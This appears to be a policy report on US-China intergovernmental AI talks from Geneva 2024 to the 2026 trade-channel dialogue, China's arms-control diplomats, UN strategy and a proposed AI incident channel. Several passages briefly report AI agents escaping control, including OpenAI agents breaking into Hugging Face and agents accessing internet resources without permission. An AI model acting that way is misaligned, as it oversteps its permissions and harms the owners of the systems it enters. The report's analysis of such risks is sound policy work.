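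The claim fits the rest of the Chinese delegation less well, because the Cyberspace Administration, MIIT and the science ministry all sent officials. Neither government published the names of its other delegates, so outsiders cannot tell how many on either side had ever tested a model. The American Commerce Department is hard to classify, because it administers export controls and also housed the government's new AI safety institute. The claim may still be right about what the Chinese delegates chose to talk about, which people in the room could know but outsiders cannot learn from the delegation lists.

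The Geneva talks produced no joint statement, project or set of rules. The two governments later agreed to hold a second round, but there is no known record of one before Biden left office. Geopolitechs found the Trump administration lukewarm about restarting the talks, though many people had expected Trump to do so after he returned to office in January 2025. The two governments spent more of their time on chips and computing power.

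### Beijing, May 2026

The Chinese Foreign Ministry was the first to announce that the talks would resume. On 19 May 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. The White House had not yet announced such a dialogue.

Trump sounded less committed. He told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, meaning limits to keep AI systems from doing harm. He said he wanted some, but that it was "a little hard" to agree on them while the two countries were competing.

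Bessent was more definite in an interview with CNBC. He said the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models from non-state actors, such as terrorists or criminals. He mentioned Anthropic's Mythos as an example of how quickly the technology was improving.

In May, the most detailed American description of the coming talks came from the Treasury Secretary, who was also the chief US negotiator on trade with China. Beijing had not publicly named anyone to lead its side. Because the Foreign Ministry had made the announcement and Yang's old department had led in Geneva, it was reasonable to expect that department to lead again.

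### New York and Washington, September 2026

He Lifeng and Bessent discussed AI in New York on Sunday 20 September, at the start of the eighth round of the US-China trade talks that the two governments call the economic and trade consultation mechanism. The round continued in Washington until 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first meeting of trade council*.

AI was one item on a long agenda. The Chinese Commerce Ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the negotiators also discussed mutual tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the arrangement they had reached in Kuala Lumpur.

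Bessent gave the fullest account of the AI part. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026), a report from Hong Kong, says he told CNBC that he had agreed with He on a formal dialogue, including an emergency line for AI safety incidents. Bessent hoped the two sides would reach a common understanding of the main risks, such as AI agents escaping control and non-state actors carrying out cyberattacks. Senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months.

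Bessent had not mentioned agents escaping control in his remarks in May. In July, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and CNBC later asked him about such cases. He blamed OpenAI's management rather than "a group of agents" and said that AI companies could slow their research whenever they liked. Having an American official blame an American company could make the subject easier for Beijing to discuss in talks with the United States, because Chinese officials would not have to begin by defending one of their own companies.

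The Chinese account was much shorter. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, described the exchanges during the trade consultations as candid, in-depth and constructive. The Commerce Ministry used the same three words about the first meeting of the trade council in November, so the stock phrase reveals little about how the AI discussion went.

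On 24 September He Yadong, the Commerce Ministry's spokesman, confirmed that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". He did not say which Chinese agencies had taken part, whereas the Foreign Ministry's list for Geneva had at least shown which bodies Beijing wanted to involve. He Lifeng may have brought officials from the Cyberspace Administration, the science ministry or even the Department of Arms Control, or relied on his trade team.

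Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The next day, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of AI, and that the two countries would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. At the summit, the two presidents seem to have confirmed what Bessent and He had already worked out in New York.

### Two names and two ways of counting

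Washington calls the new talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). It also said the two presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) give the same account of this agreement.

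Chinese officials have not followed this usage in their statements about the talks. Xinhua wrote of "a dialogue on artificial intelligence" the day after the summit. Three days later a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to keep up exchanges through the "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", in the words of Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xinhua's English reports of Wang's remarks in October and Xi's in November also use "AI". If the presidents did agree on a common term, only the US government has adopted it.

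The difference in names could mislead readers more than negotiators. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people at almost everything. The Trump administration uses it for AI in general, including models already on sale. So the American name does not limit the dialogue to distant dangers, and Bessent's examples concerned present ones. The name could still make a written agreement unclear, because the two sides would need to know whether a promise about "SI" covers an ordinary chatbot.

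Chinese ministries also differ over which meeting came first. The Commerce Ministry counts from September 2026, when AI first came up in the trade talks. Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) includes the ministry's qualification about the trade talks in its headline, but the story begins by saying only that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. Without the qualification, that claim would be wrong, because the Geneva meeting took place more than two years earlier.

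By contrast, "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" is the name the Foreign Ministry gave to the Geneva talks. The name's reappearance in September 2026 suggests that somebody in Beijing sees the new dialogue as a continuation. But Xinhua wrote that the two countries had agreed to "establish" a dialogue and in the same sentence mentioned its "next round", which only makes sense if the New York talks were the first. No published statement settles whether the 2024 dialogue has resumed or a new one has replaced it.

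What the dialogue is called affects who is in charge of it. If it continues the 2024 Geneva talks, the Foreign Ministry has a claim to run it and can invite the agencies that attended then. If it belongs to the trade mechanism, He Lifeng decides who comes. The American side has no comparable public dispute, because the White House and the Treasury use the same name.

The two governments also describe the content of the talks differently. Xinhua's phrase "risks and benefits" leaves room for Chinese requests about chips, technology transfer and help for developing countries, while Bessent has spoken mainly about risks. The title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit refers to a "fair and reciprocal relationship" with China, which is the language of Trump's trade policy.

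### From October to Shenzhen

Wang's remarks of 23 October show what the diplomats would like the dialogue to include. According to Xinhua, he said that the two countries should "not only guard against risks but also engage in cooperation". He was speaking in Xiongan, a new city near Beijing, to John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's board, and Thomas Friedman, a New York Times columnist, neither of whom was representing the American government.

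The globally applicable rules that Wang wants are hard to reconcile with Trump's position. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at the APEC (Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation) summit in Shenzhen a month later, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He added that the technology was almost completely good but had some bad elements and needed watching. Under that policy, American officials can probably accept a warning line and an exchange of testing methods, but would find global standards much harder to accept.

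Bessent set out a limited programme in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". The dialogue was also meant to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, though he warned against having illusions about their differences.

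In six months, the topics Bessent described had shifted from keeping powerful models away from non-state actors to runaway agents, an emergency line and testing before release. The Chinese government has not published an agenda this detailed, so most of what outsiders know about the planned content comes from one American official, who had an interest in presenting the dialogue as both useful to American security and harmless to American companies.

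Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on friendly terms but during a new dispute over chips. Days earlier Washington had stepped up efforts to restrict China's access to the technology behind advanced AI, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the new restrictions, sat beside Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The two sides promised more cooperation on AI and drug control, according to the Chinese readout, which gave no details.

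The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported this as one of the meeting's results. By Bessent's account, the presidents also agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

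If Xi agreed to this, it goes much further than the sentence he and Biden affirmed in Lima, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the evidence that he agreed is much weaker. VOA points out that neither government included the understanding in a written statement after the talks. Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff, reported only that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. That is close to what Wang had said in October about AI in general, and it does not mention the armed forces.

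Bessent may have accurately summarised a conversation that the Chinese side chose not to publicise, or he may have mistaken a general remark about human control for a military promise. Even on his account, the presidents did not define a "major" military action or say what a human must do to be involved. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved in some sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on such recommendations.

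Treasury Secretary Bessent is the only public source for an understanding about weapons, which is odd because this is the part of the AI agenda closest to the work of arms-control diplomats. On the Chinese side, neither He Lifeng nor the Commerce Ministry has any responsibility for the armed forces. To define the understanding precisely, Beijing would have to involve the Central Military Commission, and probably Sun's department. There is no public sign yet that it has done so.

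### Did the November round take place?

The Shenzhen summit does not seem to have counted as the next round of the dialogue, even though Bessent had said in September that officials would meet in that city. On 23 November Brookings was still asking, in an online event titled *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, how the two countries were moving ahead with the dialogue and the incident channel. A day later the Chinese news site Caixin published an article by Gilad Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposing that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A caption beside the article still described the next dialogue as due in November.

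UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from Taiwan, is the only known report that gives an exact date. It says both sides had confirmed a meeting on 27 November and that preparations were under way within the trade mechanism. The two teams had discussed the agenda, topics and participants in several rounds, partly online. The report does not give a location or say who would lead the Chinese delegation.

Little else about the preparations is public. He Lifeng, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, held a video call in early November, but Report's *Bessent and He Lifeng discuss US-China trade relations* (2026), an Azerbaijani account based on Chinese media, does not mention AI. The new trade council met by video on 13 November, and the Commerce Ministry listed tariffs and agricultural trade among the subjects but did not mention AI. Officials may have discussed AI under "other issues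 of mutual concern", or separate teams may have handled it.

There is no known report that the 27 November meeting took place, so it is not known who led for China. The governments may have postponed it, met without publicity, or announced the result later. The lack of news coverage is weak evidence for any of these. If the meeting went ahead within the trade mechanism, He Lifeng or one of his deputies most likely led the Chinese side. If it was a working session on how to test models, a more junior official from a technical ministry could have chaired it.

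### Why the lead may have passed to the trade team

A director-general led the Chinese side in Geneva, and a vice premier led it later in New York. The American leads were a senior director and an acting envoy in Geneva, then a cabinet member in New York. Since both ranks rose together, most likely one government chose its negotiator and the other picked someone of matching rank.

Washington probably chose Bessent for the AI talks before Beijing chose He Lifeng. Bessent described the talks on television in May, four months before the two men's first known discussion of AI. They already met regularly about trade, so Beijing had an obvious counterpart for him. But the public record would look the same if Chinese officials had privately suggested the trade channel before Trump's visit.

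Beijing also had reasons to like the arrangement. In Geneva, Yang's delegation could object to American chip controls but had little to offer in exchange for lifting them. He Lifeng oversees both export licensing and the tariff talks, so he can raise AI risk and chips with the same American counterpart. He could make one depend on the other, though no public evidence shows that he has.

Presidents Trump and Xi extended the trade truce, which was due to expire on 10 November, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They expected to meet again in Miami in December. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told the newspaper that farm trade would be easier to advance than AI or chip controls. If negotiators want quick results before each summit, they may give AI less time than farm trade, even if neither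 government has decided that AI matters less.

Geopolitechs interprets the earlier choice differently. It notes that the agencies that normally handle technical AI negotiations did not lead for China in Geneva, and infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to stabilise relations with Washington. It compares them with past US-China climate talks, which dealt with a technical subject and also gave the two countries something to cooperate on. The same interpretation could apply to 2026, with trade officials taking over the job of keeping the relationship steady.

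That is plausible, but there is a simpler explanation for Geneva. Two presidents had decided to hold the talks, and the department that handles the United States routinely follows up on meetings with American presidents. Officials could have given it the task without forming any view about the purpose of AI talks. In both years the lead went to whoever already managed the channel through which the subject came up, as the bureaucratic politics model would predict, though two rounds are too few to establish a pattern.

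The Foreign Ministry continued to speak about the AI talks after the trade team took the lead. Guo announced the dialogue in May, and Wang spoke about its broader aims in October. The ministry may also have helped to write the summit texts, as foreign ministries usually do. Its public role has shrunk, but it is unclear from the evidence whether it also does less in private.

He Lifeng's role in the talks also does not show that Chinese leaders now think of AI as a trade issue. Terrorists, runaway agents and military decisions are security problems, and he and Bessent agreed to discuss at least the first two. A senior economic official can chair a discussion of such problems if specialists sit beside him, as officials from four domestic agencies sat beside Yang in Geneva. He Lifeng may lack such specialists, but no published list shows whom he brought.

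A list of the Chinese participants in the November round would therefore be better evidence than the name of the chair. If the Cyberspace Administration, the science ministry and the Department of Arms Control all sent people, the trade team's leading role would seem to be mostly a matter of rank. If only trade officials came, the channel between the two governments would have plenty of authority but hardly anyone who could judge a test result.

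## What have the arms-control diplomats done in other AI talks?

Officials from the Department of Arms Control have led AI talks with Britain and Russia, and one headed China's delegation to a 2026 summit on military AI. They also speak for China at meetings about AI and development. According to public accounts, they discuss weapons when that is the meeting's subject and mostly development otherwise. None of the meetings dealt mainly with extreme risks, such as people losing control of an AI system or terrorists using one to cause mass deaths.

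### The dialogue with Britain

Sun Xiaobo co-chaired the China-UK Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence in Beijing on 20 May 2025 with Chris Jones, head of the British Foreign Office's international science and technology department. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed officials from the planning commission, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration on the Chinese side. The British delegates came from the technology department, the Cabinet Office, the business and trade department, and the embassy in Beijing.

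Yang Tao had taken officials from the same four Chinese agencies to Geneva a year earlier, so having an arms-control official as chair made little visible difference to the makeup of the team. The ministry again named nobody from the armed forces, the police or the intelligence service. The office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission attended in Geneva but was not on the list for Beijing, perhaps because Chinese leaders followed the talks with Washington more closely.

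According to the ministry's one-paragraph account, the two sides discussed the opportunities and challenges of AI and their own policies. They agreed to stay in touch on global AI governance, help developing countries build capacity, and carry out the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments governments adopted at a UN summit in 2024. The account refers to "safe" development but not to weapons, frontier-model testing or loss of control.

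British officials probably wanted to discuss those subjects. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) had urged David Lammy, then foreign secretary, to raise AI safety in Beijing, arguing that the two countries' security interests had aligned on the issue. In March 2025 Catherine West, a minister, told Parliament that Foreign Office officials were in regular contact with their Chinese counterparts on AI safety, according to Parallel Parliament's *China* (2025).

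China's ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, also spoke about testing and assessing AI risks a few days before the dialogue. He warned that "some in the UK" could stretch the concept of national security too far and hinder scientific cooperation, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI. Both governments were talking about safety that spring, so someone very likely raised it at the dialogue, but the ministry chose to publicise the development side.

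The newsletter took the start of a formal dialogue as a sign of growing mutual interest in AI governance and safety. Later events support this only weakly, since there is no known second round. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's report, *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026), Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper told Wang Yi in June 2026 that Britain wanted to deepen cooperation in fields including AI. Wang's remarks in the report do not mention AI.

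By November 2026 Britain and China were arguing about AI in public. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had judged it "highly likely" that China would often use AI for hacking by 2028. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, accused Britain of politicising cybersecurity and of damaging its own credibility in cooperation on AI safety. She also called for new international rules under the UN, according to Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026).

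The Chinese account of the British dialogue has no equivalent of the "stern stance" on technology restrictions that Beijing took in Geneva. This milder tone is more simply explained by who imposed the restrictions than by the role of Sun's department. Washington had imposed the ones Beijing minded most, so any Chinese chairman would have complained more to the Americans.

### Russia and France

The department's AI talks with Russia are mainly about military uses. Li Chijiang, then one of Sun's deputies, led a delegation to Moscow for consultations on 20 November 2025. His counterpart was Konstantin Vorontsov, a deputy director of the Russian Foreign Ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control. TASS's *Russia, China hold consultations on military applications of AI* reports that the two sides paid particular attention to cooperation in the Geneva expert group on autonomous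 weapons.

Russia and China had held similar talks in Beijing on 1 February 2024. They compared their military doctrines and initiatives on AI, according to TASS's *Russia, China discussed approaches to military application of AI*. Zhou, in *Russia and China compare notes on 'military use of artificial intelligence'*, adds that they agreed to coordinate on military AI. The Chinese statement mentioned consultations on outer space security, biosecurity and AI, but not military AI, according to The Decoder's *Russia and China discuss military use of artificial intelligence*. Beijing may have wanted to play down military discussions with Russia, or its officials may have used a broad heading.

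Wang Lei, the coordinator for cyber and digital affairs, handles separate talks with Moscow. In May 2026, he met in Geneva with Artur Lyukmanov, head of the Russian foreign ministry's information security department. They discussed three topics, including the effect of AI on cybersecurity, according to *China and Russia Held a New Round of Bilateral Consultation* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

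The foreign counterpart's job seems to affect the agenda a good deal. Russia sent an arms-control official, and he and Li discussed weapons. Britain sent a science and technology official, who discussed AI policy and capacity building with Sun.

Sun met Guillaume Ollagnier, the French Foreign Ministry's director for strategic affairs, security and disarmament, in Paris in November 2025. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and France Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-Proliferation* (2025) does not list AI among the subjects, though they could have discussed it under "other issues of common concern". France might have been an obvious partner for the department on AI, because Xi Jinping and President Emmanuel Macron had agreed to work more closely on AI risks in a ten-part declaration in May 2024, according to Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance,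 agreeing to work closer* (2024).

There is also no known record of the department leading AI talks with Pakistan, although Pakistan is a close partner of China. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs included no such talks in the department's list of recent activities in March 2026, but that list had only seven entries.

### The military AI summit in A Coruña

Li also led the Chinese delegation to the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Governments hold these summits outside the United Nations. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on the use of AI in war. China and the United States did not, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

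Li explained what China calls "human-centred" military AI. He asked countries to act prudently, give up the "obsession with absolute military advantage", obey the laws of war and keep relevant weapon systems under human control. He wanted governments to manage military AI by tier and category, and the UN to play "its due role" in building rules with broad support.

He also said China would continue to bring AI into its armed forces, stay out of an AI arms race and "maintain policy transparency". That may mean being open about its intentions but not about the details of its forces, as China is with nuclear weapons.

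Li's remarks, as the department published them, include no reason for staying out of the declaration. The fullest explanation comes from Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, whose article Geopolitechs summarised. Jin gave several reasons for China's decision:

- The declaration used vague terms such as "responsible use".
- It did nothing to offset the advantages of countries that had developed military AI early, so it could preserve Western dominance.
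- Some provisions seemed ideologically biased.
- China was catching up quickly in military AI and needed room to develop and deploy its own systems.

Jin also thought China and the United States shared two problems. Military AI is so secret that nobody can easily check whether others are keeping their promises, and the technology changes faster than governments can write rules. Both countries therefore saw the declaration as incomplete and of little practical value.

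These reasons do not fit together well, because a declaration with no practical force would hardly have limited China's freedom to develop weapons. Chinese officials may have feared that a voluntary text would later become the basis for binding rules, or they may have seen no point in signing when Washington would not. Jin is a journalist, so his article shows how a Chinese newspaper explained the decision and may not match what officials were thinking. Li publicly supported prudence and human control at the same summit, so China probably did not object to the idea of responsible use.

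### Military AI at the United Nations

On 15 June 2026, Ambassador Shen Jian presented China's proposals at informal exchanges on military AI that the UN General Assembly had arranged. He called for human control of relevant weapon systems and a framework that is "inclusive and consensus-based" and has "universal participation", according to Fudan University. He said that China gives priority to preventing risks and that the UN should play "an appropriate role".

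Shen described the UN's role more modestly than Chinese diplomats do for civilian AI, where they want it to be the "main channel". Li had used a similarly modest phrase in A Coruña. The difference may come from translation or habit, but it would make sense for a government to want more UN involvement in training courses than in its own weapons programmes.

Requiring consensus also gives each major military power a veto. The Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons, whose mandate ends in 2026, works by consensus. In September 2025 Brazil spoke there for 42 countries that were ready to start negotiating a new agreement based on the group's draft text. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's list of the 42 includes France, Germany and Pakistan but not China, Russia or the United States. The General Assembly, by contrast, can adopt a text by majority vote.

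Shen and Li both used the language of arms control, referring to strategic stability, humanitarian law and the danger of an arms race. But in their published remarks, neither proposed the profession's more practical tools, such as limits on a particular system, notice to other countries before a test or a way to check compliance. Li's tiers could lead to specific limits if China said which systems belong in which tier.

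### Civilian AI

China's most successful UN initiative on AI is the General Assembly's July 2024 resolution on international cooperation in capacity building. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, meaning no country forced a vote. Training for poorer countries is an easy cause to support. The resolution gave China a UN basis for the action plan, courses and Group of Friends that followed.

One example of this work is the Group of Friends meeting at UN headquarters in May 2026, which drew representatives from more than 50 countries and international organisations. Chinese and foreign experts described uses of AI in engineering and in computing for deep space. Fudan University reported that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, wanted international cooperation to be based on policy, science and capacity building.

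In 2025 the General Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other participants, and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Ma Zhaoxu, then a vice minister, spoke at the launch of the Dialogue in New York that September. He said every country had a right to develop AI and to share in decisions about it, whatever its size or wealth. He also said governments should stop overstretching the idea of national security. Ma promised Chinese support for training and infrastructure, but did not mention weapons or loss of control over AI.

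The largest Chinese AI event of 2026 was the World AI Conference in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended, along with 1,568 experts, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that around 80 countries and organisations sent senior representatives to the governance meeting held alongside it.

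Xi Jinping used the opening to offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, and to propose cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), a Greek report, adds that he wanted AI to stay under human control and opposed putting one country's security above other countries'.

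Sun spoke in Xi'an the next month. His *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (Sun, 2026) followed the four headings of Xi's speech. He praised digital copies of ancient manuscripts from Dunhuang and Chinese help with AI models in less widely spoken languages. On security, he said that some models could reportedly attack critical infrastructure and that countries must work together to prevent malicious use.

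This is the closest Sun is known to have come in 2026 to discussing extreme risk under his AI title. But he did not suggest a test, a warning system or a shared limit. He moved on to the rules China had already made at home.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 conference in Shanghai but did not secure formal approval there, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Chinese government was stepping up preparations and inviting others to join.

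Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before the conference opened. The organisation is an independent intergovernmental body with its headquarters there. Its stated purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". UN Secretary-General António Guterres watched the signing, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

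The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, including Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. News reports don't list the United States or any country in Western Europe. According to Fudan University, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed two weeks later, at about the same time as the five countries whose signing Liu Bin attended. That brought the total to at least 37.

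The Foreign Ministry recruits members for the organisation and represents China in its public business. Wang Yi signed the agreement for China, and Assistant Minister Liu Bin invited other governments to join the organisation. In Xi'an, Sun listed it among the "public goods" that China provides to the world. No known report shows that his department negotiated the agreement, but it could have helped, since one of its jobs is to organise treaty negotiations.

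WAICO could become a place to discuss AI safety, but its published description does not require members to test models, report incidents or limit weapons. Most of the leading AI companies outside China are also based in countries that are not members. A WAICO safety rule would therefore affect Chinese developers, if Beijing enforced it, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

### Do arms controllers bring an arms-control agenda?

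The table sorts the meetings since May 2025 in which an official from the department, or the ambassador for disarmament, is known to have spoken about AI. It leaves out training courses and the department's ordinary work on weapons. The last column includes only what appears in public accounts of the meetings.

| Meeting | Chinese speaker | Main subject | Extreme risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with Britain, May 2025 | Sun Xiaobo | AI policy and capacity building | Not mentioned |
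| Talks with Russia, November 2025 | Li Chijiang | Military use | Not mentioned |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | Li Chijiang | Military use | Human control of weapon systems |
| Talks with Russia, May 2026 | Wang Lei | Cybersecurity | Not mentioned |
| UN exchanges, June 2026 | Shen Jian | Military use | Human control of weapon systems |
| World AI Conference press event, July 2026 | Sun Xiaobo | Development | Not mentioned |
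| Xi'an meeting, August 2026 | Sun Xiaobo | Development | Attacks on infrastructure, human control of AI |

Sun and Li are from the same department, but in Shanghai and Xi'an Sun mostly did not talk about security the way Li did in Spain. The subject of the meeting and the people on the other side explain the agenda better than the department does.

Some of these meetings are a rather unfair test, because the organisers had already chosen the subject. A diplomat addressing a meeting on AI and human development can hardly spend his speech on missile warnings. The British dialogue is more informative, since the two governments could put whatever they liked on the agenda. Even there, the points the Chinese ministry published were about development and global governance and included no arms-control proposal.

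Extreme risk comes up in three of the seven meetings, as a short passage or a general principle. No Chinese arms-control official has publicly offered another government a specific measure against AI-aided terrorism or loss of control. The British and Russian talks were private, and officials may have gone further in them than they said afterwards.

### Why does China prefer the UN?

Chinese diplomats say they prefer the UN because it gives every country a voice. Most countries have no frontier AI company and little influence over those that exist, so others decide how safe the technology will be and who may buy it. A forum in which Zambia sits beside the United States is fairer to them than a meeting of a few rich countries. China also made this argument about cyberspace long before it had much AI to protect.

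A more sceptical reading is that the UN suits China's interests. Developing countries form a majority there, and many of them want the training and infrastructure that China offers. UN discussions on AI are slow and have produced few binding rules, so China can support them without restricting its own laboratories or armed forces. The United States also looks obstructive whenever it refuses to take part.

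Much of the evidence fits both readings. For example, the capacity-building resolution gave poorer countries something they wanted and also gave China influence. The cases that help tell the two readings apart are those in which equal voice conflicts with Chinese interests.

China abstained in 2025 when a large majority of the General Assembly, including many developing countries, voted for human control over nuclear command systems. It also did not join the 42 countries that wanted to negotiate on autonomous weapons. The sceptical reading fits this record on weapons better, because a government that cared mainly about equal voice would have had good reason to side with the majority in both cases.

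WAICO is harder to interpret. Ma said it would reinforce the UN's Global Dialogue, and its founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter. It also gives a seat to some countries that rarely shape technology policy. But if the UN is the main channel, it is not obvious why the world also needs a separate body in Shanghai, where China will probably have more influence than it has in New York or Geneva.

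Other evidence counts against the idea that China simply wants to avoid limits. The declaration in A Coruña was made outside the UN and its critics thought it weak, so China did not need to turn to the UN to avoid it. Mao Ning called for new UN rules on AI and cyberattacks, though she was answering an accusation and gave no details. Chinese diplomats also want a binding system of checks on biological weapons, which shows that they accept firm rules when China gives up little by following them.

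China also deals directly with Washington, despite its preference for the UN. On 28 September 2026, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether the dialogue with the United States would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the Americans, Xinhua reported.

Wang Yi's October proposal that the United States and China discuss global rules went further. If two powers draft rules for everyone else, other countries do not have an equal voice, even if the draft later goes to the UN. Xinhua reported that Wang made the proposal at a forum on global governance, where he also spoke of reforming the system with the support of many countries.

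The equal-voice argument therefore seems sincere enough for civilian AI, where China gives up little by making it, but much weaker for weapons. The end of the Geneva group's mandate in 2026 will be a fairly good test. If China backed negotiations on a binding agreement covering systems its own armed forces want, the sceptical reading would be much less convincing.

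## How would a warning of an AI incident travel between Washington and Beijing?

Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced which office would send a warning through the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026, which office would receive it, or whether anyone would have to reply. By late November there was no known report that the channel was working.

### What the two governments have agreed

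After the New York talks on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for national security incidents. He wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* pointed out that he did not explain how the mechanism would work.

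Within a week both governments had announced the channel in almost the same words. The White House text refers to a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese State Council's text refers to one for "AI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The similarity suggests that negotiators agreed on the wording together. Neither version limits the channel to national security, so the only source for that limit is Bessent's remarks.

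Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry included the channel in an eight-point list of what the presidents had agreed on. He Lifeng's trade team had discussed it with Bessent. Both the diplomats and the trade officials therefore have some claim to run it.

In his New York speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to "serious incidents", which may or may not mean the same as national security incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

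| Detail | What is public |
|---|---|
| Threshold for a warning | Bessent's phrases "national security incidents" and "serious incidents", with no definition |
| Contact points | None in either country |
| Contents of a warning | Nothing |
| Duty to warn or to answer | None |
| Start date | None |

The most important question is which incidents would require a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said one likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. By that test, Washington would have had to tell Beijing in July that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, although both companies were American. Washington would not have had to do so if warnings were required only for incidents that threatened the other country.

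Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has good reason to report its own accident, because silence could make the accident look like an attack. It is very unlikely to report an attack it ordered. It might warn of an attack by criminals or terrorists, but the warning would probably draw on secret intelligence, so officials would take longer to approve it. Bessent has said future talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to such groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

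Triolo also thinks both governments would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without them, officials may have nothing to pass on. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times worried about the same gap and doubted that the two governments would use the system effectively when companies had no part in it.

### Earlier lines between the two capitals

The United States and China have had emergency lines for almost thirty years, but in several crises Chinese officials did not take the call. The equipment has rarely been at fault.

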